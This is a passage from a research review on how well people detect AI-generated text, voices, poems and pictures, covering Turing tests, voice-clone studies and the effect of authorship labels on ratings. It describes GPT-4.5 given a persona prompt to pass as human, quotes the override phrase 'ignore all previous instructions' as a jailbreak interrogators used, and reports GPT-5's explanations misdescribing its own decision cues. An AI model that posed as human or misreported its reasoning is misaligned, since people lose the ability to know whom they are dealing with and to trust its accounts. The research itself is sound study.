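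Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in an exploratory study comparing five prompts and seven models. The 73% is therefore a result for the most successful prompt, much as the 65.7% was a result for the best fifth of the generated profiles, and does not describe how human GPT-4.5 sounds in ordinary use. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

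One possible objection is that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, not the model. Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference" in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the preprint of the same study. ELIZA also depends on what its programmers wrote, and developers could train a language model to behave this way without a prompt. The journal version still defends the result but concedes that the models' failure without a persona is significant. For anyone judging where a text came from, a model's usual style is a poor guide to how it will sound with different instructions.

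Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators cannot directly observe whether a witness is human, so they compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A machine can seem more human than a particular person because it can fit that idea better. People also differ in how well they fit it, so if two people competed, one might regularly seem more human than the other. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if they, like it, had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

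Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, which was borderline statistically significant, and ELIZA 17% of the time.

The lower figure for GPT-5 could be due to the extra time or the change of model. LLaMa-3.1 is a better comparison because it was tested in both versions. Its share among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, although a drop of that size could also be due to chance.

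Many people who come across AI text online only read it and cannot question its author. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students transcripts from an earlier Turing test in which each interrogator had talked to a single witness. The students judged the most successful GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people 58% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.6. Like the persona-prompted GPT-4.5, this witness was the best of several the researchers had tried.

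Across all the transcripts, the readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators who had held the conversations. The readers may have done worse because they couldn't ask questions. But the interrogators came from social media and the readers from a university's pool of psychology students, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### What interrogators relied on

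After each game, Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to explain their choice. The most common reasons, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error or a casual phrase. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Many interrogators cited only a feeling. One, who was 87% confident, chose GPT-4.5 (witness A) and wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Another, equally confident, wrote "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile" about a real person and judged ELIZA to be the human.

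Interrogators were most often correct when their reasons concerned how directly a witness handled questions or what the witness did not know. One noticed that a witness always replied to a question with another question. Another correctly chose a witness as human because the witness did not know something that "any AI should know". It is easy to instruct a model to use slang and make typing errors, but feigned ignorance has to be convincing on whatever subjects the interrogator raises.

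Interrogators' questions were mostly social. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of questioning Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer them easily because their training data contains so much writing on these subjects.

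Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's prompt, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did either, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway.

Interrogators also relied on their expectations about AI, not just about people. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI system. This helps explain why ELIZA, a 1960s program, did as well as GPT-4o without a persona.

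### Encoding and readout

People may fail to tell human from AI text because the texts contain nothing that distinguishes them, or because people don't use the differences that exist. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured these possibilities separately in *Beyond pass or fail*. They call the information in a text about its source "encoding" and the judge's use of that information "readout".

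Zhao and colleagues used answers to the Strange Stories test, which asks why a character in a short story behaved a certain way, such as by lying or being ironic. People and GPT models had answered the same questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that mistakes about the story's meaning could not give away the source. Each of 3,824 participants saw one story with one human and one AI answer. Half the task versions asked them to pick the AI answer, and the other half the human one.

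To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. They then trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to identify the human answer in each pair. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also took the test, each judging pairs that contained its own answers.

| | Pairs with GPT-4 answers | Pairs with GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |
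| People picking the AI answer, d′ | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the human answer, d′ | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT model picking the AI answer, d′ | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| GPT model picking the human answer, d′ | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to identify than GPT-4's, but all four d′ values are significantly above zero, so people still did better than chance. Very roughly, a d′ of 0.77 here means that people were right two thirds of the time, and 0.27 means about 55%. Picking out the AI's answer and picking out the human's are logically the same task, since either choice settles which is which, yet people did better when they looked for the AI. Perhaps they had a clearer idea of how AI writes than of how people do.

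Readers can't directly compare these values with the ones for faces. Zhao and colleagues' formula in effect multiplies by 2 where the usual formula for pairs multiplies by √2, which makes their values about 40% larger. They also calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only eight judgments. Under their correction for extreme scores, no value can exceed about 2.6, so GPT-5's 2.09 is close to the maximum.

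The classifier could still easily identify the source of the text, even with GPT-5. Like the face classifier, it had the advantage of labelled examples. But Zhao and colleagues had chosen the 12 features from what judges mentioned in their explanations, so readers could notice these differences.

Participants' accuracy declined partly because of the cues they chose. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and participants correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Participants made little use of these differences and kept relying on length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants had learned their cues from older models. Consistent with this, participants who often used chatbots relied on punctuation and typing errors to identify the AI answer.

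Encoding also weakened more than the classifier's accuracy suggests. A drop from 98.3% to 92.5% means its errors more than quadrupled. Its d′, calculated with the usual formula for pairs, fell by about a third, from 3.0 to 2.0. People's sensitivity fell by 43% when they picked the AI answer and by 75% when they picked the human one. Because these falls are larger than the classifier's, they show that GPT-5's answers had become harder to separate from human ones and that people had also become worse at using the differences that remained.

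GPT-4's results as a judge show how a valid cue can produce a reversal. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to pick the AI's or the human's. This was usually correct in the first case but usually wrong in the second (d′ = −1.11). It relied on length about as heavily as people did but interpreted it backwards, as people did with facial proportions.

Judges may also misdescribe how they decide, so their explanations may be unreliable even when their verdicts are accurate. Zhao and colleagues compared the features that judges mentioned with those that predicted their choices, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). People scored 0.64 and 0.62 in the two tasks with GPT-4's answers. GPT-5, judging its own model's answers, scored 0.30 in each. For example, its explanations listed detail as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to label detailed answers as human.

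Nobody told the models in this experiment to imitate people, which may be why there was no reversal. In the experiments with profiles and chat partners, the reversals appeared where researchers had picked texts or prompts for their ability to pass as human. AI-written poems, covered in a later section, seem to be an exception.

A disguised text can still contain information about its source. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had automated judges identify the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. When the AI witness had a persona, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9% for people and from 95.8% to 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. But GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text, was about as accurate with personas as without them, and got 89.4% right overall. The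 persona changed the features that people and Claude relied on but left others intact.

GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's replies do not have the statistical patterns of a modern language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Both models may have had an advantage over people with the other witnesses, because their training data could have included text from the models they were judging, as Hager and colleagues note.

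AI-written social media posts also differ measurably from human ones. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine openly available models write replies in the style of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers adjusted the models and selected replies to make them more human-like, a classifier identified the source 70% to 80% of the time, and emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences. Making the replies harder to detect also tended to move their meaning further from what the real users had written. Most of the models were small, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

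### "A machine wrote this" and "this is fake"

An experiment in which participants only label items "real or fake" mixes judgments of truth with judgments of authorship, because a language model can summarise a true news story and a person can invent one.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, used a website called JudgeGPT to measure judgments of source and legitimacy separately. Participants read short news items, which included true and false stories from both human and machine sources. They rated each item on one slider between "machine" and "human" and another between "fake" and "legitimate". Across 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, human and machine items received almost the same average ratings on both sliders.

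That result is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human-written items, too few to rule out a modest difference. The paper also states that all 1,054 participants judged at least five items each, which would give more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports fewer.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, used 918 judgments and found that GPT-4's items seemed far more human than any other model's. The later paper found no significant difference between GPT-4 and five other models.

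JudgeGPT uses separate sliders for whether an item was written by a human or a machine and whether it is legitimate or fake, but it is uncertain how far participants kept the two questions apart. Neither paper reports how closely the two ratings were related. The earlier one describes a sceptical group of participants who tended to rate items as both machine-written and fake, and a trusting group who leaned towards human and legitimate. It also reports that people got worse at spotting fake news over a long session while their ability to identify the source stayed fairly steady, which would be surprising if both answers came from a single impression.

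Experiments with labels provide firmer evidence. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, but the effect was only a third as large as labelling it false. Participants marked these headlines down because they assumed that an AI had written them without human supervision. The label lowered trust in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. A mistake about who wrote something can therefore lead people to doubt correct information.

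## Voices: about as real as human ones, but not more so

Experiments with voices have mostly failed to produce the reversals found with faces and with selected texts. Lavan and colleagues looked for one using synthetic voices made with tools from ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech generation. They made 40 generic voices by choosing only a gender, an age and an accent, and 40 clones by giving the software about four minutes of recordings of each speaker. They thought the clones were most likely to seem hyperrealistic, because each one imitated an actual person.

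Listeners called the voice clones human almost as often as the real recordings (58% against 62%), but the generic AI voices only half as often. Queen Mary University of London announced these results under the headline *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, which is true only of the clones.

Because the human recordings had scored lower alongside clones than alongside generic voices, Lavan and colleagues played all 120 voices to 50 new listeners. This time listeners called 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices human. The average d′ for clones was 0.13, which is tiny but significantly above zero, so listeners were still slightly better than chance. (The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 72% and 39%. Those give about 0.9.)

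These results rule out a large reversal for this kind of recording, but not a small one. Lavan and colleagues estimated that the odds of a listener calling a clone human were 0.86 times the odds for a real voice, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.17, where any value above 1 would be a reversal. Some individual clones sounded more real than the speakers they copied and others sounded much less real, but each comparison rests on one short recording of each voice.

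### Dominance and trust

In the first two experiments, listeners rated how dominant and trustworthy each voice sounded. Generic AI voices, which sounded least human, averaged 58.1 out of 100 for dominance, compared with 40.4 for human voices. Clones had a smaller lead, averaging 49.4 compared with 44.0 for human voices.

Trust followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Listeners trusted the generic voices about four points more than human voices, a statistically significant difference, but the clones' lead of about two points was not significant. If listeners trusted voices because they sounded human, the clones should have scored higher and the generic voices lower. A researcher who used trust ratings in place of origin judgments would have wrongly concluded that the generic voices were hyperrealistic. Trust and realism differed in a similar way for diffusion faces.

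Earlier research had mostly found synthetic voices less likeable and less trustworthy than human ones. Lavan and colleagues also cite work in which clones seemed warmer and more competent than the original recordings, but only to listeners who did not know the speaker. They suggest that designers could use the difference between trust and realism to give an assistant a voice that people like but still recognise as artificial.

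### Sounding like a particular person

A clone is also meant to sound like a specific speaker, which is separate from sounding human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 American speakers.

In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener did so 83.3% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11.1%, so listeners were not simply inclined to say "same".

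Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They called 67.4% of the real voices and 39.2% of the clones real, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Evidently, a clone can pass for a particular person's voice and still sound artificial when listeners are asked whether it might be.

These listeners did much better than those who judged clones for Lavan and colleagues, although both teams used the same company's cloning tool. One reason may be that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their recordings, human ones included, and avoided hesitations, while Barrington and colleagues left such things in. No listener misjudged six of Barrington and colleagues' clips. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and words like "um". The clones may also have been worse, because Barrington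 and colleagues gave the software only two short clips of each speaker.

Longer clips and unscripted ones were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones, and 83.3% for clips in which a speaker read out a question and then answered it. Because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, Barrington and colleagues could not fully separate the two effects.

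### Spoken conversation

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Turing test of nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and reply aloud. Volunteers held short conversations with the systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese. Li and colleagues then put these recordings, along with recordings of conversations between people, in an online game. The 397 players listened to dialogues of roughly 20 to 60 seconds and judged whether the second speaker was human or machine.

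In English, players judged human speakers to be human 86.7% of the time, while the best speech-to-speech system, Kimi-K1.5, passed as human only 30.8% of the time. The highest rate for any synthetic speaker was 37.8%, but that was for Nari-TTS, a text-to-speech model that read out both parts of a written script and never had to respond to anyone. In Chinese, the rates were 70.0% for people and 23.0% for GPT-4o, the best speech-to-speech system. The systems fell short of both the 50% pass mark set by Li and colleagues and the rate for human speakers, which is the more useful comparison.

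A model that reads out a sentence only has to deliver it plausibly. In a conversation, a system must also decide what to say and fit its tone to what the other person just said. To find out where the systems went wrong, Li and colleagues had annotators score the dialogues on 18 features. The systems came close to people in coherence, memory and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and emphasis, rarely hesitated or audibly breathed, and sounded emotionally flat. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too readily. In one example from Li and colleagues, a system responds to someone's plan for five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

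The scripted dialogues help separate the effect of the voice from that of the conversation. Li and colleagues adapted some of the scripts from real conversations, so the wording should have offered few clues. Players still usually recognised the speakers as synthetic, so the voice alone was often enough to identify them. But most of the speech-to-speech systems did worse at passing as human than the text-to-speech models, which suggests that their conversational behaviour also made them easier to recognise.

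In typed conversation, giving GPT-4.5 a persona was enough to make it seem more human than real people. Li and colleagues also gave their voice systems roles, such as a friend or a taxi driver, and in some cases told them to sound more human, but this did not make them seem more human than real people.

The players heard recordings, so they could not ask questions. Li and colleagues had also evened out the pauses between speakers and discarded many human conversations that contained interruptions, because the systems could not yet interrupt in the same way. Someone on a live call would have all of these cues and might do better. But the results date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may be more convincing.

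### Easier to understand, but still recognisable

Patti Adank and Han Wang, who study how people perceive unclear speech, found that AI voice clones were easier to understand than the people they copied, though they had expected the opposite. In the main experiment, described in Dolan's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (2026), 80 British listeners heard sentences through static and typed the words they made out. Half the sentences came from ten human speakers and half from their clones. Listeners got 67.5% of the words right for the clones and 54.1% for the humans. According to AIP Publishing's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), the clones kept their advantage with elderly listeners, with American listeners, and with sound filtered to mimic a cochlear implant.

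Although the clones were easier to understand than the human voices, listeners who heard a clone and a human say the same sentence picked out the human 70.4% of the time, a d′ of about 0.76.

Both results may have the same cause. As Dolan explains, human speech contains tiny involuntary changes in pitch and loudness, which the clones lacked. A smoother voice could be easier to understand in noise and easier to recognise as synthetic. But Adank has not yet established the cause, and plans to adapt an open-source cloning system to look for it.

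### Why is there no reversal?

Lavan and colleagues suggest that speech may be harder to fake than a photograph because it unfolds over time, and people have a lifetime of practice at following how it changes. If so, detection should improve as recordings contain more natural timing and intonation. The table compares their first two experiments with those of Barrington and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Every d′ is calculated from the average rates so that the values are comparable.

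| Synthetic voices | Synthetic called human | Real called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones reading one sentence | 58% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Clones in scripted and unscripted clips | 39% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Generic voices reading one sentence | 41% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Best text-to-speech model, English dialogue | 38% | 87% | 1.4 |
| Best speech-to-speech system, English dialogue | 31% | 87% | 1.6 |

Clones were hardest to detect when they read a single sentence and easiest to detect in dialogues. This fits the explanation, although the software, the listeners and the editing of the recordings also differed. Barrington and colleagues' most accurate listeners mentioned inflection more than any other cue, and Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, note that clones often fail to reproduce natural changes in pitch. Duration alone seems to matter less, since Li and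 colleagues found no significant relationship between a dialogue's length and how accurately people judged it.

Another possibility is that voice generators are less advanced than image generators, though better imitation alone would only bring d′ down to zero. It would become negative only if synthetic voices had more of the qualities that listeners take as signs of a human than real voices do.

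Sounding more human than real speakers seems especially difficult for voice clones, because a perfect copy of a speaker would sound exactly as human as the original. Generic voices do not have this limit. They are the closest equivalent to StyleGAN2's faces, which also do not copy any particular person, but listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiments detected generic voices more easily than clones.

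Two small experiments from 2026 appear to show listeners doing worse than chance. In the first, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam calls to 22 people. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips human and five of the eight human clips AI. Average accuracy was 37.5%, which implies a d′ of about −0.6 or lower, yet they report a d′ near zero. The human clips also came from only two speakers reading scripted hesitations such as "uh" and "um", which are hard to read naturally and may have made the speakers sound artificial.

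In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of each recording that sounded synthetic. The listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. But the score was the share of each recording they marked, so someone who correctly flagged one suspicious moment would still be scored as missing most of the synthetic speech. Listeners' ratings of qualities such as how mechanical a voice sounded differed between real and synthetic speech, so they had noticed some of the difference.

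*Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that voice clones can seem more human than real voices. The researchers recorded 86 non-native English speakers living in the United States, cloned their voices with three different systems, and played the results to 177 Americans who spoke only English. On five-point scales, listeners rated the clones as more humanlike, warmer, more authoritative and more trustworthy than the original recordings. They also thought the clones sounded much more like native speakers.

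The clones had lost some of what made each speaker distinctive. A classifier trained to recognise speakers from their original recordings was right 85% of the time, but one trained and tested on clones was right only 53% of the time. Faces generated by a GAN similarly cluster near the average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that listeners find voices more humanlike when they are fluent and have a standard accent, so a clone that moves towards both will seem more human.

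If that is right, the choice of speakers may matter more than the quality of the software. Zhou and colleagues found the effect with all three systems, two of which were open-source. Lavan and colleagues mostly cloned British and American speakers and chose recordings without obvious reading mistakes, so the software had less to smooth out. Even so, their British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent.

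However, Zhou and colleagues asked whether each clip sounded "humanlike", a deliberately ambiguous question. Listeners might give a hesitant reader a low score without suspecting that the voice was AI-generated. In a pilot by Lavan and colleagues, ratings of how real a voice sounded correlated strongly with human-or-AI answers, but listeners may not take "humanlike" to mean "real". Asking people to label Zhou and colleagues' recordings as human or AI would show whether the reversal is real.

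## Liking a work and believing a person made it

People who don't know the source of a poem or picture are more likely to credit it to a person if they like it. People also tend to rate the same work lower if they believe an AI made it.

### Poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found both effects in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write poems in the style of well-known poets and did not select the best ones. In their first study, 1,634 people each read five poems by a real poet and five imitations, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They got 46.6% right, slightly below chance, which means they called the AI poems human about seven percentage points more often than the real ones. In Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025), Machery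 describes AI poems as "more human than human".

This reversal is much smaller than the one for White faces. But Porter and Machery found it without selecting the AI texts, unlike the researchers who found reversals with online profiles and chat partners. They did choose the human poets, who included Chaucer and T. S. Eliot, neither of whom many readers find easy. People might have judged plainer human poems to be human-written more often. As PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* points out, the AI poems also imitated real poets, which probably made them harder to tell from human ones. The imitation could explain low accuracy, but not accuracy below 50%.

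The second study added ratings. Its 696 participants read five poems by people (Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky) and five AI imitations of other poets. They rated each poem from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, such as how beautiful or moving it was. As Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* explains, Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told a third group nothing about who wrote them. Right after rating each poem, the 230 people in the third group also judged whether a person or an AI had written it.

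In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed that group's answers. These readers judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems to be written by a person, a d′ of about −0.15. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, with an average of 5.30 compared with 4.18 for the human poems.

Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well on both questions because they were easy to understand. Non-expert readers enjoyed them more and took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. When a human poem was hard to follow, they mistook its complexity for the incoherence they expected from a machine.

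In terms of the lens model, liking is a cue that people interpret backwards. Chen and colleagues found that each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality raised the chance of a "human" answer by 11.5 percentage points, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. The figure was almost the same for AI and human poems. But the AI poems had higher ratings, so relying on liking misled readers. If the same relationship holds from one poem to another, the AI poems' lead of 1.12 points should have made readers about 13 percentage points more likely to judge them human. The actual gap was six percentage points, so readers probably also noticed differences that pointed towards the right answer.

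Some readers gave a poem's merit as their reason for judging it human or AI-generated. Chen and colleagues searched the comments from Porter and Machery's first study for words of praise and criticism. Readers had judged the poem human 90% of the time when their comment mentioned something like beauty, soul or meaning, compared with 7% when it called the poem something like generic or soulless. But at most one comment in eight contained either kind of word, so most readers explained their answers in other ways or may not have known what had swayed them.

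### Favourite pictures

The main data in *Beauty Is Human* come from a much larger test posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2024. It included 24 pictures by people, from fifteenth-century paintings to digital illustrations, and 26 by AI image generators. The organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, such as malformed hands. The 11,123 participants judged whether a human or an AI had made each picture, and most then named a favourite.

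Respondents called human-made pictures human more often than AI ones, at 63% against 42% (a d′ of about 0.5). They were also more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source. These respondents called their favourite human 76.6% of the time, while people who had not chosen the same pictures called them human 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone else.

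For all 50 pictures, the people who liked a picture best were more likely than the others to think a person had made it. Even *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture that fooled few people, seemed human-made to 22% of those who liked it best and 9% of the others. The gap was about the same for AI favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4). Liking a picture therefore made people more accurate if a person had made it and less accurate, by a similar amount, if an AI had.

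This is a change in response bias. Chen and colleagues treated human pictures as the signal and found that the criterion c was 0.66 lower for favourites, a large shift towards answering "human". Sensitivity was no worse. The shift did not help respondents, because AI pictures were slightly more common among their favourites (55.6%) than among the other pictures they judged (52.2%).

Of the 1,106 respondents who most disliked AI art, giving it the lowest possible score, 37% chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. Overall, 47% of these critics chose an AI favourite, compared with 60% of the admirers who gave AI art the highest score. The critics were the most accurate group over the whole test, with 63.9% correct. But among people whose favourite was an AI picture, 80% of the critics believed that a person had made it, compared with 56% of the admirers.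 This was partly because the critics had picked AI pictures that looked human to other people too, but on the same pictures they were still about nine percentage points more likely than the admirers to say "human".

Looking for technical flaws made almost no difference either. The bias towards favourites was 23.4 points among respondents who said they had mainly searched for small errors, such as the wrong number of fingers, and 23.8 among those who said they had treated good or creative art as human. The respondents were readers of one blog who had chosen to take a difficult test, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other people and pictures. But a smaller experiment found a similar pattern. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, report that participants liked AI images more than human ones overall.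 According to Chen and colleagues' account, participants also gave lower ratings to the images they believed an AI had made.

### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, more than one of which could be true. One is that people enjoy a work more when they believe a person made it. This would explain why the link was strongest among people who dislike AI art, at 24.8 points compared with 16.6 among its admirers. It also fits the design of the picture test, because respondents chose a favourite after judging all the pictures and could have picked one they had already decided was human.

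People may instead treat their enjoyment as evidence. If they think that moving art requires a maker with feelings, they may take being moved by a picture as a sign that a person made it. This would explain why the link between liking and belief remained among admirers of AI art, who are presumably less prejudiced against it, and why it also appeared with poems, which readers rated before judging who wrote them. But rating the poems first does not show that readers formed an opinion of them before guessing the author. Porter and Machery had told participants on the consent page that the study concerned authorship, so readers may have been guessing while they read.

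Some quality of the work might also lead people both to like it and to believe a person made it. For example, someone who recognises a famous painting may love it and know that a person painted it. Recognition cannot be the main cause, because the link was just as strong among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before. The impression that a picture has a purpose or meaning is harder to rule out as a cause, since AI pictures can give it too.

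Or people may want their answers to match. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which 65 people rated the attractiveness of 60 images and sorted them into computer-generated and man-made. Participants gave lower ratings to the images they sorted as computer-generated, whichever task came first. A wish for consistency would produce that result, but so could the other explanations.

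In the poetry study, readers who had to guess who wrote a poem rated it 0.89 points higher when they believed a person had written it. Readers who were told that a poet wrote the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than readers who were told an AI did. A guess should affect ratings less than a firm statement from the researchers, especially one that named a famous poet. The gap among readers who guessed was just as large, which suggests that belief was not its only cause. This is weak evidence, because the figures come from different people and some readers may have doubted or ignored what they were told.

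Which explanation is right matters to anyone who uses ratings. If enjoyment changes beliefs about the author, readers are wrong about the author but their ratings still reflect what they thought of the work. If beliefs change enjoyment, ratings of unlabelled work already include a bonus for seeming human. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to tell the two explanations apart. In older research, people's moods affected how satisfied they felt with their lives, but this effect disappeared once researchers pointed out the cause of the mood. If people use enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, pointing out an unrelated cause of their enjoyment should similarly weaken the link between enjoyment and belief. If belief comes first, it should make little difference.

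### What labels change

Experiments can isolate the effect of belief by keeping a work the same and changing only its label. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who judged creative writing more harshly when they believed it came from an AI. The researchers tried to reduce this penalty, but it persisted, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

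Swapping author labels shows how much of a preference depends on them. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the incident in the same styles. They then showed 556 people pairs of passages and asked which one better matched the named style. Some participants saw no author labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped ones. The researchers also gave the same task to 13 AI models.

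Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had used a similar design with more practical texts. They collected 16,200 evaluations from online workers, who chose between human and AI versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI version in each experiment.

| Task and judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
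|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Literary style, AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| Readable introduction, people | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Clear and relevant summary, people | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive paragraph, people | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

People slightly preferred the AI version in every task when no labels showed who wrote each version. True labels moved their choices towards the human version, and swapped labels moved them towards the AI version, which they now believed a person had written. Labels influenced AI models more than people on the same task, so replacing human judges with AI ones would not remove this bias.

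Haverals and Martin's label for the human passages also named Queneau, so his reputation may account for some of the effect. It cannot account for all of it, because Zhu and colleagues used only the words "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" and found a larger effect. Their workers had less reason to care who the author was, since having a human author doesn't make a summary clearer. A reader of a poem, however, might reasonably value the fact that someone lived through what it describes. Whether a label distorts a rating therefore depends on the question the rater is supposed to answer.

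When texts have no labels, people's choices fall roughly halfway between their choices with true labels and their choices with swapped labels. For literary style, the midpoint is 54.7% and the figure without labels is 55.3%. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the midpoint and the figure without labels differ by less than three percentage points. Hiding the source therefore seems to work reasonably well for comparing human and AI texts, at least when people think each kind was written by a human about equally often.

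Readers of short stories show the same two tendencies. In 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment in *Judgment and Decision Making* with 1,682 adults. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each participant read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and some were misinformed about whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing a story had a human author raised ratings by another 3%.

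The 3% result is firmer because it compares the same stories under different labels. The 6% and 8% come from only three stories of each kind, and different stories could have given different figures. *Bot or not*, a preprint with 1,498 participants in its first study, found the same pattern, but it seems to be an earlier version of the same work, so it is not independent support. In a second experiment by Sears and Weisberg, about 900 people judged who had written a text and were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another.

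An informal test suggests that the preference extends beyond ChatGPT's early models. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on a blog, some by award-winning authors and some by a more recent AI model. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers could not reliably tell which were which, and preferred the AI stories.

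Hiding a work's origin and disclosing it can therefore bias ratings in opposite directions, though not by the same amount. The poetry data allow a rough estimate. Suppose that believing a person wrote a poem adds 0.81 points to its rating, as Porter and Machery's labels did. Without labels, readers believed this of 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones, a difference that explains only about 0.05 points of the AI poems' lead of 1.12. With true labels, every human poem and no AI poem would get the extra 0.81 points, which would cut the lead to about a quarter of a point.

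Hiding who wrote these poems therefore favoured the AI very slightly, while naming the author would have biased raters strongly against it. The bias from hiding the author would be larger for texts such as the messages GPT-4.5 wrote with a persona, which people judge to be human far more often than messages humans actually wrote. An accurate label corrects raters' beliefs about the author without making their ratings of the work accurate.

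### Kitsch

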